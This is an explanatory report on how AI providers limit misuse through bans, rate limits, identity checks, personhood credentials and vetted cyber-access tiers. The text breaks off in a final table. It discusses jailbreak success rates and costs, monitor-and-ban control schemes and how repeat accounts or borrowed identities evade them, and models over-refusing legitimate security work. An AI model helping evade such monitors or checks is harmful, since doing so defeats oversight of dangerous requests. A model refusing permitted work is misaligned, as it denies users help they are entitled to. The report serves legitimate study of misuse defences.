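# Account bans, identity checks and access tiers as defences against AI misuse

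## What account-level defences are and what they are meant to replace

Companies that sell access to AI models limit misuse by training and filtering the models to decline harmful requests, and by controlling who may use them, how much, and with which safeguards switched on. The controls on users include usage policies, identity checks, caps on volume, special permissions for vetted professionals, and bans. Account-level enforcement means warning, limiting or banning a user or organisation because of what the account has done over time, not because of one request. These user controls work only if the company runs the model on its own servers, because someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need an account to use it.

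The owner of a piece of code may ask an AI model to find its exploitable flaw in order to repair it, and a thief with a stolen copy may send the same request in order to break in. Researchers call such help dual use because it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A rule based only on the wording of the request must allow it for both people or block it for both. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a very similar example and concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm had got in the way of good-faith security work.

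The same problem extends beyond software flaws to phishing, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. The text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the harmful part is the linked page or attachment, which the model never receives. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. A user can explain a legitimate purpose in the prompt, but a phisher can type the same explanation.

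### Refusal and its limits

A refusal occurs when a model, or a filter around it, declines a request because of its content. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Robustness is how well refusals withstand attempts to defeat them.

AI models have a poor record of resisting jailbreaks, but they have improved. In December 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. However, two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, rose from minutes to several hours over successive model generations.

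The cost of finding a jailbreak now varies widely between models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It estimated $58 for Grok 4.5. It found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost above $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, so a skilled attacker might do better.

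Even safeguards that rarely fail can be broken by someone who is allowed to keep trying. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, put the chance that a jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons would succeed at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. If attempts were independent (they are not quite), an attacker with a 1.4% chance per try would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in fifty tries. Closing the account after the fifth try would cut the chance of a success from that account to about 7%, without any change to the model.

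Strict refusal also harms legitimate users. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) distinguishes over-refusals, which block legitimate users, from under-refusals, which let harmful requests through. Moving the refusal threshold reduces one error but increases the other. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that some of OpenAI's security partners had run into refusals of dual-use questions, and that this was partly why the company built a more permissive model for vetted users.

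### From sign-up to ban

At several points in the life of an account, the provider can learn something that no single prompt contains. The order of these points varies, and many users encounter only a few of them.

At sign-up the user accepts a usage policy, which makes later abuse a breach of contract but reveals little about an individual. A business customer may also have to declare what it is building. Payment gives the provider a card, a billing country and a record that may link the account to others. An identity check matches a person to a government document, usually with a live selfie, and gives the provider a legal name to compare with those of people it has banned. Wybitul puts the one-time cost of commercial checks at under $2 a user. Banks call the wider practice of establishing who a customer is, before and during service, "know your customer", or KYC. Most AI accounts undergo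 less thorough checks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on running models, found authenticated accounts and traceable requests at all four providers it examined, but distinguished these measures from full regulatory KYC.

Next comes the rate limit, a cap on how much an account may use in a given time. OpenAI's *Rate limits* offers three reasons for having one: to prevent abuse such as flooding the service, to share capacity fairly, and to manage load. OpenAI places paying organisations in usage tiers according to the total credit they have bought. In November 2026 the tiers looked like this:

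| Usage tier | Total credit bought | Monthly usage limit | Requests per minute (Astra, Sol and Terra models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $5 | $500 | 5,000 |
| Launch | $100 | $5,000 | 10,000 |
| Grow | $500 | $200,000 | 15,000 |

OpenAI learns from this that a customer pays, which is some evidence about fraud but very little about the customer's purpose. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, an organisation's tier there depends instead on its usage history and the standing of its account, and new customers may start below the standard limits as a precaution against fraud and abuse. Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* adds that a deposit does not move a customer to a higher tier. This makes a new account less useful to someone who wants high limits quickly. Both companies set limits for whole organisations, so a firm with a thousand employees counts as one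 customer.

Rate limits hamper misuse that needs many requests, such as spam or distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), but they do little against misuse that needs only a few good answers. On OpenAI's cheapest paid tier, a person could in principle send three hundred requests within the first minute.

An access tier is a level of permission with its own entry conditions, models and safeguards. Unlike a usage tier, it cannot be reached by spending alone. The provider may ask about a user's profession, employer or certificates before granting access. Vetted-access programmes, for example, relax safeguards for approved users, so someone asking about code they own can get an answer that a stranger using the same words would not.

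Once the account is in use, the provider can monitor it. Stateful monitoring judges a request together with the account's earlier ones, so it can detect a project that no single request would reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil that this is far easier than building safety into the model, since an analyst can take time to examine perhaps hundreds of requests. They also acknowledged that in 2024 there was little reliable evidence of how well it worked, because developers published so little. The method depends on records, which expire. Ansari notes that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that approved customers can arrange zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of their requests and answers.

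Human review brings in evidence from outside the conversation. A reviewer may recognise the text of a disinformation campaign that has already appeared on social media, whereas the conversation alone may not show where the text would be used. If the reviewer finds a violation, the provider can respond in several ways. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes giving a warning, a temporary cut in access or a ban to a user whose requests a filter keeps blocking. A warning can also help show whether the user tripped the filter by accident, since such a user has every reason to stop. A banned user can then appeal and supply context that the reviewer lacked. An appeal lets the provider correct a false positive (a legitimate user flagged as abusive), but abusers can also lie in their appeals.

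### From waiting lists to verified users

The approach is older than ChatGPT. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers, ran a waiting list, and let in users it had approved. Developers also needed approval for applications built on the model. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, prohibited others, such as spam, and judged the rest, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

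*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and gave a theory of it. Structured access is a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system that prevents harmful use and stops the user from removing the restrictions by modifying or copying the system. Shevlane's central observation was that a model is both information and a tool. A developer who publishes the file gives away both permanently, while one who provides the tool through a server can watch how people use it, change the rules and shut out those who break them.

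Shevlane also distinguished software controls from procedural ones. A developer who does not want a model to diagnose patients could remove medical material from the model's training data, or leave the model unchanged and turn away customers who plan to use it for diagnosis. Turning customers away preserves more of what the model can do, but it gives the developer a good deal of power over other people's work. Shevlane answered this objection by proposing that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access.

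In 2026 OpenAI moved further towards procedural defences, at least for computer security. It began its trusted-access pilot in February and added tiers in April, giving users who passed stricter verification access to more capable and more permissive models. Axios described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. But in its February announcement, OpenAI still described training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials.

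### The strong claim and the weak claim

One claim about these controls is that they can replace robustness, so a provider may still prevent serious misuse even if anyone can jailbreak its model. This is easily confused with the weaker claim that they add to robustness.

Wybitul's title suggests the strong claim, but the paper offers only an untested conceptual framework in which verified credentials unlock categories of sensitive content. Its most convincing argument concerns over-refusal. If a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, honest users lose nothing, and those who verify can get help they would have been denied. This argument holds even if the controls fail to stop a determined attacker whom the model would have helped.

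*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, first posted in 2024 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the fullest defence of the strong claim. For biology, it proposes removing sensitive material from the general model and offering it through a separate, more expensive service, whose customers submit a passport or something similar. Several automated monitors score each exchange, human experts read the most suspicious ones, and anyone they catch seeking a weapon faces a permanent ban and a referral to the FBI. The argument depends on the attacker needing many answers while the provider needs to catch only one request.

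In Redwood's worked example, a catastrophe takes 100 requests, and flagging 0.1% of innocent traffic is acceptable. If the monitors flag only 5% of a competent attacker's requests, the chance of catching at least one of the 100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%, so even this low detection rate would be good enough.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that each request has an independent chance of being caught, whereas a trick that fools the monitors once may well fool them again. Redwood Research acknowledges that the scheme fails against someone who can consistently get past both the model and the monitors, but hopes that varied monitors and quick bans will keep attackers from practising. The second assumption is that a banned person can't return. With a 5% chance of a ban per request, an account lasts 20 requests on average, so someone who can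 always open another needs about five accounts to finish. Fake or borrowed accounts would therefore make a ban only a minor setback. Even on the original numbers, about one in 200 people who tried would get through, which is why Redwood would tighten or close the service once more than three investigations were open.

Another premise has weakened over time. Redwood assumed that a would-be bioterrorist would need the equivalent of many hours of advice from future, more dangerous models, spread over at least hundreds of requests. By February 2026 OpenAI was describing models that work autonomously for hours or days, so one instruction can now replace a long conversation. Providers can still monitor the agent's steps, so the asymmetry has shrunk but not disappeared. Redwood thought providers had far more slack with cybercrime, perhaps 100,000 requests before damage reached $100 million, but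 doubted that a provider could demand identity documents from every customer of its main service.

The monitors are models too, so the strong claim still requires some robustness, though less of it and spread over more places. This makes it closer to the weak claim than it first appears, and few people oppose the weak claim. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, presents blocking safeguards and monitoring together as defence in depth. Ansari finds that most such controls are already in commercial use, but judges that they work only against users of low to medium capability, and only where the company deploying the model cooperates.

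How useful a control is depends on whether it can tell malicious users from honest ones, whether a user the provider has removed can come back, and how much it burdens honest users. A passport establishes a user's name but not their intentions. How well a ban works depends largely on how hard it is to get a new account. At Redwood's rate of 0.1%, a service with a million innocent requests a day would send a thousand of them to human readers. Wybitul adds that linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and that researchers in countries that do not issue the right certificate would be excluded.

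## Identity checks on Claude and OpenAI accounts

OpenAI began asking developers for identity documents in April 2025, and Anthropic began asking some Claude users a year later. OpenAI required the check for access to its most advanced models. Anthropic has described its check mainly as a step for accounts its systems have already flagged, although its published rules allow much wider use.

### Who has to show a document

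OpenAI's scheme first applied to organisations that use its API, the interface through which a customer's own software sends requests to a model. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), verification required a government-issued ID from a country the API supported, and one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. These rules slowed down banned customers but didn't stop them, since one passport could in principle verify about four organisations a year.

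OpenAI has since tightened the rule. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lets a person verify only one account or organisation, however long they wait, and further attempts may lead to a block. OpenAI has also added a business check, which may require the customer to supply a legal name, an address, a tax or registration number and a description of how it plans to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI may compare these details with official records. Some products require the business check, some the personal one, and some both. A customer who fails keeps its existing access, but staff cannot override the result and OpenAI will not explain it.

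OpenAI also occasionally asks some ordinary users for a government ID to confirm that they are eligible to use its services, and it allows no exceptions, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* It is unclear how often this happens. In June 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* that a ChatGPT prompt had demanded a document and a live selfie video. It claimed that such checks were spreading to the general public, but based this on a single user's screenshot.

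Anthropic began limited identity checks in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. A new privacy policy followed on 8 July. The triggers listed in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* are worded so broadly that they could cover almost anything: a user may see a prompt when accessing certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures.

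In June, Anthropic's spokesperson gave a narrower explanation. In TechCrunch's *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026), the spokesperson pointed to a colleague's statement that the change updated the appeals process and affected a "small subset" of users, whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. On that explanation, the check benefits users by giving them a chance to clear their names before losing their accounts. But a prompt that appears when someone opens a particular feature isn't an appeal, and Anthropic would not say how many users were in the subset.

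Business customers are only partly exempt from identity checks. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the July changes to the Free, Pro and Max plans, which leaves out Team and Enterprise customers and API developers. But Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, now also describes business verification, in which a representative gives the organisation's legal name, address and registration number and shows their own photo ID. An earlier version of the page covered only individuals.

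The privacy policy presents the identity check as voluntary ("if you choose to do so"), but refusing can mean losing the service. Балакирев (2026) reported in *Нейросеть Claude начала блокировать аккаунты россиян после верификации*, citing the newspaper Izvestia, that Claude's features remained unavailable to Russian users until they completed the check.

### From the photograph to the record

Anthropic uses an outside firm, Persona, to run its identity checks. The user first photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic and OpenAI both require the physical original and reject photocopies, screenshots and licences stored on a phone.

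Software then reads the name, date of birth and document number and checks whether the document looks authentic. Such software typically compares the layout with known examples from the issuing country, checks that the printed details match the machine-readable lines, and looks for signs that the camera is pointing at a screen or a printout. The chip in a modern passport would be stronger evidence than the document's appearance, because the issuing state has digitally signed the data on it, but in its instructions, Anthropic asks only for the document and a phone with a camera.

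Next the user may have to take a live selfie, and the Russian users had to turn their heads while doing so. The movements are part of a liveness test, which is meant to distinguish a person in front of the camera from a photograph, a mask or a recording. The software also converts the document portrait and the selfie into templates, lists of numbers describing each face, and accepts the pair if their similarity score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more genuine users, much as a stricter refusal rule stops more misuse but also blocks more legitimate requests.

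Anthropic lets people retry a failed identity check, since many failures come from blurred photographs or poor light, and anyone who runs out of attempts can contact the company. Passing doesn't guarantee that someone keeps their account. Anthropic's earlier help page listed four reasons it might ban someone after a check: repeated violations of the usage policy, creating an account in an unsupported location, other breaches of the terms, and being under 18.

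Persona holds the images of the document and the face. Anthropic can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. It keeps the result of the check but does not copy the images to its own systems. Anthropic decides how long Persona may keep the images but has not published the period. It has removed from its help page a sentence requiring Persona to delete data within limits Anthropic had set. When TechCrunch asked when deletion happens, Anthropic's spokesperson did not immediately answer. Roblox, a gaming company that also uses Persona, told its users that deletion is immediate. OpenAI's verification page does not give a retention period or name a firm that does the checking.

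### What a passed check establishes

A provider might want to know whether a real person is behind an account, whether that person is who they claim to be, whether it has banned them before, and whether they mean harm. A passed identity check is good evidence on the first two, at least for the moment the person faced the camera.

Face matching is now very accurate under good conditions. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best algorithms fail to match fewer than 1% of genuine pairs of good-quality photographs when set to wrongly accept about one in a million pairs of strangers. Matching a phone selfie to a worn driving licence is harder. When NIST examined 189 algorithms in 2019, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common in some demographic groups as in others. Newer algorithms have improved, but a provider still needs to know how its vendor's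 system performs on its own customers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published that information on its verification pages.

Matching a face to a passport doesn't show whether the provider has banned that person before. To find that out, the provider or its vendor has to keep some record from earlier checks and compare each new user with it. OpenAI needs such a record to enforce its limit of one account or organisation per person.

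A provider could check for returning banned users by comparing document numbers, but a person with a passport and a driving licence has two. A name and date of birth are harder to change, though strangers sometimes share both. Comparing faces would catch someone who returned with a different document, but each newcomer has to be compared with every banned face, so even a very low error rate can produce many false matches. Suppose a provider has a list of 100,000 banned faces and its software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. The chance that an innocent newcomer matches at least one face on the list is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%. For a group whose false matches are ten times as common, it is about 63%. A provider could set a stricter threshold or have people review the matches.

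Recognising banned users who return also conflicts with privacy. Deleting everything as soon as the check is over best protects users if the vendor is later hacked, but the provider then can't recognise a banned person who comes back. Keeping templates or document numbers indefinitely makes bans last longer but would make a breach more damaging. Choosing a retention period therefore partly means deciding how long a ban should last, which makes it more unfortunate that Anthropic hasn't published one.

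An identity check provides almost no direct evidence of harmful intent, because someone planning their first crime can have a valid passport. *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, by the analyst firm Forrester, predicts some deterrence, because people may behave better when a company knows their name. It also predicts that Anthropic will find it easier to connect a user's activities. Both effects are plausible, but Forrester gives no measurements of either. A name may be most useful after the harm, when an investigator wants to know who was responsible, and in combination with other evidence, as when a provider checks the identity behind an account it has already flagged.

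### Forged and borrowed identities

In February 2024 the news site 404 Media reported on a service that sold images of fake IDs for $15 each, and one of them passed the identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. A check that requires a live photograph of a physical document and a matching selfie is harder to pass. Antipov (2026) reports in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* that members of Chinese-language forums have complained about the poor quality of AI-generated documents and warned that the sites offering them may be collecting customers' photographs.

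In the first half of 2026, Antipov reports, Persona analysed more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected as fraudulent for companies in many industries. In 86.2% of these cases, someone had shown the camera a fake image or another imitation of a face, and 76.5% of the attempts involved no AI-generated image. Most of the fraud Persona catches is therefore still of older, simpler kinds. The real share of AI fakes could be higher, because the figures exclude any AI-generated face convincing enough to pass the check.

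The more serious weakness is a borrowed identity, where one person passes the check and someone else uses the account. The document is genuine and the live face matches it, so every test can work correctly without identifying the account's actual user, and better face matching does not help.

Asking prices give a rough idea of what it costs to get an account in another person's name. According to Antipov, the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for Claude accounts in the names of Indonesians at 350 to 2,400 yuan (very roughly $50 to $350). The price depended on the subscription plan, so part of it paid for the subscription. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026), citing the Telegram channel Baza, reports that intermediaries in Russia charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles (around $50 or $60) for verification in another person's name. The people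 who lend their documents receive only a small part of that.

These are second-hand reports of advertised prices, and they give no success rate. The Hong Kong advertisements offered no guarantee against a later ban, and Life.ru notes that customers in Russia may also lose the account after paying. In September, Persona introduced a product for re-examining suspicious checks after they are complete. Antipov adds that nobody outside the companies knows whether Anthropic uses it, or how well Persona detects stand-ins.

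Still, even rough prices help show which users a check can keep out. At $50, a borrowed identity costs a returning user perhaps 25 times what the provider pays for a commercial check, which Wybitul estimated at under $2. That price is a considerable obstacle for a curious teenager or for a spammer who needs thousands of accounts. A thousand accounts would cost the spammer $50,000, to be paid again after each round of bans. But the price would hardly deter someone who needs only a few accounts, such as the attacker in Redwood Research's example, whose five or so accounts would cost about $250.

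Some people have lost their accounts after submitting genuine documents. In October 2026 users reported that Anthropic had closed their accounts immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. One was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available, who said he had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) found no restriction based on nationality in Anthropic's list of supported regions, and some holders of Chinese passports had passed verification. Anthropic had not commented, and the cause remained unclear. A user in Georgia received a letter saying that automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" of violations and that staff had confirmed them, but the letter did not specify the violations.

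Russian media added to the confusion in November by reporting that Anthropic was about to shut out employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule dated from the previous year. If the October bans did enforce rules about location or ownership, the checks had a different purpose from catching dangerous users. They also gave people with Russian papers a reason to borrow someone else's identity, and Life.ru links the demand for intermediaries to the mass checks that began in October.

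### What users give up

ConductAtlas's comparison of policy versions shows that, under the July policy, Anthropic may collect an image of a user's identity document, the ID number and date of birth on it, a photo or video of the user and a template of their face during an identity check. Some US states, including Illinois, give such templates special legal protection. The Miami Herald observed that people can change a stolen password but not the geometry of their face.

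In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an intruder had accessed data held by a customer-support contractor, and that photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs may have been exposed. Those users had submitted the IDs to appeal decisions about their age. The contractor was not Persona, and the arrangement differed from Anthropic's. But the case is relevant to any appeal process that requires proof of identity, because users who may have been flagged by mistake have the strongest reason to submit their documents.

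Developers had raised this worry when OpenAI launched its scheme. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on the company's forum, one objected that biometric data might be auctioned if a partner went bankrupt, or stolen by hackers, leaving the people affected with little remedy.

TechCrunch notes that the US government can also require Persona, an American company, to hand over information on its servers. Anthropic's July policy permits disclosure to law enforcement when the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to comply with the law, to prevent serious harm, or to address fraud and other illegal activity. The January version already allowed disclosure for legal and safety reasons, but a verified account may now connect a conversation with a passport, where previously there might have been only an email address and a payment card.

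This connection could discourage people from asking about an illness, an abortion, a sexual problem or a crime they have witnessed. Evidence suggests that people change what they read when they know about surveillance. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the revelations about US surveillance in June 2013. An ID check might have a larger effect, because Wikipedia's readers did not have to identify themselves and people reveal far more when they talk to a chatbot than when they read an encyclopedia. But most Claude users never see an ID check, if Anthropic's "small subset" is accurate.

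Other people are willing to be checked but can't pass. Anthropic and OpenAI both reject expired documents, temporary paper IDs and digital licences, and OpenAI accepts IDs only from its list of supported countries and territories. A refugee whose passport has expired, or someone waiting for a replacement licence, may therefore fail without having done anything suspicious. At OpenAI they would usually be denied an advanced model but keep their existing access, while on Claude they could lose the account.

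Anthropic answers several of these objections on its help page, where it promises to collect only the minimum identity data, encrypt it, and not use it to train models or share it for marketing. Its contracts with fraud-prevention partners allow them to use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. Some of the criticism has concerned Persona's ownership more than its technology, because Founders Fund, the investment firm co-founded by Peter Thiel, has backed both Persona and Anthropic. During an earlier dispute over Discord's age checks, Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, said that Thiel is not on the board and has no role in the company's operations.

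The promises are sensible, but users have to take most of them on trust. According to its help page, Anthropic uses verification data only to confirm who someone is and to meet legal and safety obligations. Under its privacy policy, however, it may also use the data to administer accounts, investigate fraud and resolve security issues. The wider description is probably more realistic, because a company would need those uses to enforce bans.

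Forrester also expects some users to leave for providers that don't ask for documents, or to run a model on their own computers. Their original provider can then no longer monitor them at all. Some dishonest users would probably leave too.

### Proving one person without a name

Much of the loss of privacy comes from the provider asking for a name when it mostly needs to know that the user is one real person and that it hasn't banned them. Cryptographers have known for decades how to prove such facts without revealing a name. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed using this idea against AI-era fraud, in what they called "personhood credentials". Their scheme mainly requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to trace a person's activity across services, even if the services and the issuer compare records.

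One way to build such a credential starts with a government office or specialised company checking a person's identity once. This issuer examines the person's identity document and face, and confirms that they don't already have a credential. The person's phone then generates a long random secret, *s*. The issuer signs the secret without seeing it, using a blind signature, which is like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer knows that Maria Lopez has a credential, but it doesn't know her secret.

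When Maria opens an account with an AI provider, her phone calculates a pseudonym, *p* = *F*(*s*, provider's name), where *s* is her secret. *F* always gives the same result for the same inputs, and nobody can work backwards from the result to *s*. Her phone sends *p* with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that *p* comes from a secret signed by the issuer and reveals nothing else. The provider learns that the account belongs to one verified person.

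If the provider bans Maria, it puts *p* on a list. She can change her email address, her card and her phone number, but when she applies again her secret and the provider's name are the same, so her phone can produce only the same *p*. The ban holds even though the provider has never learned her name. At another company her pseudonym would be different, so the two companies couldn't tell from the credentials that they shared a customer, and one company's ban would have no effect at the other.

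A stricter version hides even the pseudonym. Maria gets a new label for every session, and her phone proves that none of the labels on the ban list came from her secret. The proof takes more computation as the list grows. More importantly for misuse prevention, the provider can no longer link her sessions, so it loses the stateful monitoring that might have revealed a harmful project. The stable pseudonym looks like the better compromise for an AI company.

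Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts digital IDs, so both would have to change their rules to use a credential of this kind. The rental market would also remain, because someone willing to lend a face and a passport for a small payment might lend a credential too. However, each person would have only one to lend at each provider, and a ban would use it up. If a provider accepted credentials from five issuers that didn't compare their lists, though, one person could open five accounts.

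The provider would also be unable to give the police a name, and a referral to the FBI was essential to Redwood's plan. It might still have the user's payment details, network address and conversations, any of which could identify the user. That would help investigators but weaken the promise of anonymity. People without documents would still need an issuer willing to accept some other proof.

If Maria loses her phone, letting her create a new secret would give her a new pseudonym everywhere and free her from every ban, but refusing would shut her out for good because of an accident. The issuer could allow replacements only at fixed intervals, perhaps once a year, but a ban would then last no longer than that interval. Similarly, OpenAI's original rule let the same passport verify another organisation after 90 days.

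## Vetted access for security work at Anthropic and OpenAI

Passing an identity check reveals little about a person's intentions, so vetted-access programmes for security professionals also look for evidence about the work, such as a record of reported software flaws, a testing certificate or permission from the target's owner. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run such programmes. Google's Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026).

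Security professionals need looser safeguards because they often have to act like attackers. In a penetration test, a specialist tries to break into a client's systems with the client's permission. A red team does much the same while imitating a real adversary. Both may need an exploit, code that uses a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't. Even someone who only wants a flaw repaired may have to write an exploit to prove the flaw is real.

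### Anthropic's three tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview so capable of powering cyberattacks that it withheld the model from the public. It offered access only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that these companies would use the model to look for flaws in their own products. In June Anthropic added 150 organisations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

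Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the first version of its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. One independent researcher, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), was blocked in the morning and had Anthropic's approval by the afternoon.

On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), every tier includes the same models, among them Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. The tiers differ in how much cyber work the safeguards still block. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for applicants, gives the main terms:

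| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
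| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

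Defense Access requires the least evidence. Applicants pass Anthropic's usual identity or business check and describe their security work. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) described eligible researchers as people with a record of reported vulnerabilities, but Anthropic doesn't list such a record among its application requirements.

To qualify for Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs one recognised credential in its own name. This could be membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams) or a recent credit for a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws). A smaller firm without such a credential must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive-security certificates. It also needs public information about its services and proof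 of recent work, such as a client reference.

A company's own red team has to prove the company takes security seriously, for example with an independent audit report or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least 12 months. The team must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It must also use certificates, published research or a redacted test report to show that its members can do the work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public register, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

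Applicants for Specialized Access must show they are authorized to test systems such as power grids, flight software or transfers between banks, and must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use Defense Access.

Some activities remain banned in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a service unusable, often by flooding it with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Approval covers an organisation's own security work, but using the models to serve clients requires separate permission. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion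 if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### Controlling keys as well as people

Anthropic approves people and organisations, but a customer's software often gets access with an API key, a string of characters that it sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can send requests as the approved customer without going through the identity check, the review of certificates or the background check. A key can leak through an ordinary mistake, such as an employee publishing it along with some code.

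This is why Anthropic wants keys replaced every seven days. If a theft is equally likely at any point in a key's life, the thief has three and a half days on average before the key expires, which is plenty of time for an automated agent. So from 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow static or long-lived keys. Organisations using the other two tiers through Anthropic's developer console must already turn keys off. Anthropic recommends that a program instead prove where it is running and receive a temporary pass.

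Logins have a similar weakness. A criminal can build a fake login page and pass the victim's password and one-time code to the real site before the code expires. A hardware security key prevents this because it works only at the real site's address. OpenAI has required these keys for all individual accounts in its own programme since 1 September 2026, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026).

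Seat limits reduce the number of logins that someone could steal. In the two higher tiers, an organisation may add only members of the team it named in its application, and every administrator takes up a seat. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can enforce rules about seats and keys in software, but it asks organisations to attest that they have background checks and network controls, which is weaker evidence.

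### OpenAI's path to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's programme grew out of its models' rapid progress at hacking in 2025. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that their score on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company began its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot in February 2026.

In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that it had trained to refuse fewer security requests and that could analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI presented the model as available to a wider range of verified defenders than Glasswing served, according to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic's Mythos for cybersecurity*. But Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model* (2026) reported that access also started with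 a limited group, because the model was more permissive. OpenAI intended the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to be more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5 during approved work, but not much better at security tasks, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5-Cyber Amid Growing AI Cybersecurity Race*.

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers of a wider security programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and gives approved users general-purpose models without the usual cyber filters around them. Daybreak Red is for exploit development and other offensive testing, and gives approved users models that OpenAI has trained for that work. OpenAI then measured how often each combination of model and tier would answer advanced requests, for example to bypass a login or combine several flaws into one attack:

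| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
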